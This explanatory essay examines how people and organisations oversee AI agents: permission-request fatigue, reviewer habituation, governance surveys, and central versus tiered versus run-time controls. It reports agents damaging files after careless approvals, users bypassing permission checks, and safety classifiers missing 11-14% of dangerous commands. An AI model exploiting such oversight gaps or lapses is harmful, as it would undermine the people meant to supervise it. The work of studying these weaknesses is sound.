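| A model clears some actions and refers the rest to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Each request explained the consequence in plain language, and no user saw more than 18 requests. That may be why these users blocked about 60% of unwanted actions while Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands, though the tasks differed greatly. Yan also counted every unwanted action equally, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved and many people would welcome.

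The advance rules did worst because users seldom used them to allow or forbid an action outright. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Fewer requests alone therefore did not make people more careful. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the result needs repeating.

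*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The AI-written code may have improved, which could also explain the higher approval rate and fewer comments, but the study had no direct measure of code quality to test this.

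Users' own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approved them by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. The last figure may well be too low, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

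### Why frequent requests weaken the important ones

Suppose a developer gets 200 permission requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one arrives about every 50 working days. Reading every request for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, or almost 42 hours for each dangerous request, and few people would keep that up. If software cleared most of the routine requests and left five a day, including all the dangerous ones, reading those for 15 seconds each would take little more than an hour over the same 50 days.

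Users also learn from experience to approve requests, because even a careless approval nearly always turns out fine and lets the work continue, while refusing after a careful check takes time. By the time a dangerous request arrives, the user has already approved thousands of others.

People check requests more carefully when they seem to matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans its agent presents. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users will say no to the agent.

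Users can recognise an important approval request only if its wording shows what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make its effect clear (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

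Too many approval requests can also lead people to remove the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that using an agent was pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### How many organisations have rules?

Surveys suggest that most organisations still lack formal rules for AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) analysed answers from 536 security and IT practitioners whose organisations were using AI or planning to. It found that 41% reported a strict policy on using generative AI for security tasks and 36% reported a formal AI risk programme, compared with 35% a year earlier for the latter. It also found that 63% said they lacked visibility into where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed.

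Among 57 senior security leaders, 50% reported a formal programme. Bromiley calls the 14-point gap between them and the comparison group a real difference in perception. Even if all 57 answered and both groups were random samples, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. SANS lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and several security companies, which benefit if readers decide they need better controls. SANS also sells security training.

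AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its report *Reimagine 2026*. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes the report and a separate survey that it cites, which AWS commissioned from Strand Partners. Over half of the European businesses surveyed used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly. AWS sells AI services, so it benefits when customers adopt AI faster and with fewer obstacles.

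ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled over 3,400 people and found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the lower AWS figure doesn't contradict the others. None of these figures measures how many organisations have an enforced gate.

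### Staff who stop asking

The executives interviewed by AWS said that review processes designed for six-month IT projects now handle work that takes days. If a two-week experiment waits a month for approval, two-thirds of the total time is spent waiting. Some teams then stop asking for approval, and the AWS report concludes that policy is pushing AI use "underground". Chris Cochran of SANS similarly argues in Bromiley's report that telling staff not to use AI leads them to hide their use of it.

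This is plausible, but the evidence is testimony. A firmer test would compare unapproved use before and after an organisation made approval faster. Existing figures mainly show that organisations are losing track of unapproved use. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of organisations unable to tell whether staff used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. AvePoint, which sells the kind of governance software the report recommends, commissioned the survey of 750 business leaders. The rise may also reflect the spread of AI into ordinary products, which has little to do with slow approval.

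*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a report in which 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls. This figure supports gates only if organisations without breaches were less likely to lack such controls. If 90% of them also lacked controls, the controls made little difference.

### Central approval, risk tiers or run-time limits

Organisations can have one central body approve every use of AI, require human approval only for riskier uses, or rely mainly on technical limits while the system runs. Each approach has a different drawback.

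| | Central approval for every use | Approval tiered by risk | Limits at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every request waits, including harmless ones | Only riskier requests wait | Little, once engineers have built the limits |
| Missed risks | Overloaded reviewers may approve without thinking | A wrong classification lets a risky use skip review | A harmful use may stay within the limits |
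| Accountability | Clear if one named person decides, less so with a committee | Someone has to own the classification rules as well as the approvals | Rests with whoever set the limits, though a classifier's decision can be hard to explain |

Central approval lets reviewers see AI proposals from across departments. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes technology and consulting firms where central teams of AI practitioners and business experts decide which AI ideas to pursue. It also found that practitioners who assessed several ideas together could pick out the high-risk ones and improve the safer ones, and that they rejected some ideas mainly on ethical grounds. A central reviewer may also notice when many departments rely on the same model.

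Supporters of tiers reply that this attention is wasted on harmless requests. Markovic reports that the Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to set the risk level and controls for each use, based on whether it involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed design with no results from use, would require advance approval only for actions with serious consequences and let departments supervise their own agents within company-wide limits.

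Whether tiers miss fewer risks depends on two error rates. Let a be the share of risky requests that reviewers catch when they see everything, b the share they catch when they see only the higher tiers, and m the share of risky requests that the classification wrongly clears. Tiers catch more risks when:

b × (1 − m) > a

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the risky requests they see when they review everything, and 80% when they have fewer to read. Sorting requests into tiers then catches more risky requests than reviewing everything, as long as the classification wrongly clears less than 25% of them. If extra work doesn't tire the reviewers, the two catch rates are equal, and tiers do worse if any risky requests are wrongly cleared. A committee that handles five requests a month therefore has little reason to use tiers, but one that handles 500 probably has good reason to.

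The case for run-time limits is based on speed. IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) argues that control "can no longer hinge on human approval gates" when agents make thousands of decisions a day. IBM has a commercial interest in companies redesigning their systems, but its argument holds for individual actions. It is much weaker against approving access in advance, because the decision to let the support agent read customer records comes up perhaps a few times a year.

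A classifier is a less dependable run-time limit than a fixed database rule. Anthropic's classifier allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a simulation, Yan's classifier, which sorted tools by consequence, failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked.

Even perfect technical limits don't ensure that a use of AI is acceptable. A CV screener can unfairly reject women while reading only the files it has permission to read. Someone has to consider that risk before the employer switches the screener on, and answer for the decision afterwards. Run-time limits are therefore a better substitute for approving an agent's actions than for approving its purpose.

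An organisation could test these trade-offs on its own requests. It could randomly assign departments to central or tiered approval for six months, and add invented requests with known faults to both queues. It could then compare the share of faulty requests each process missed and how long genuine requests waited. Software would have to withhold access for every invented request, even if reviewers approved it. Comparing network logs from before and after the change would also give some idea of whether faster approval led staff to stop using unapproved tools.
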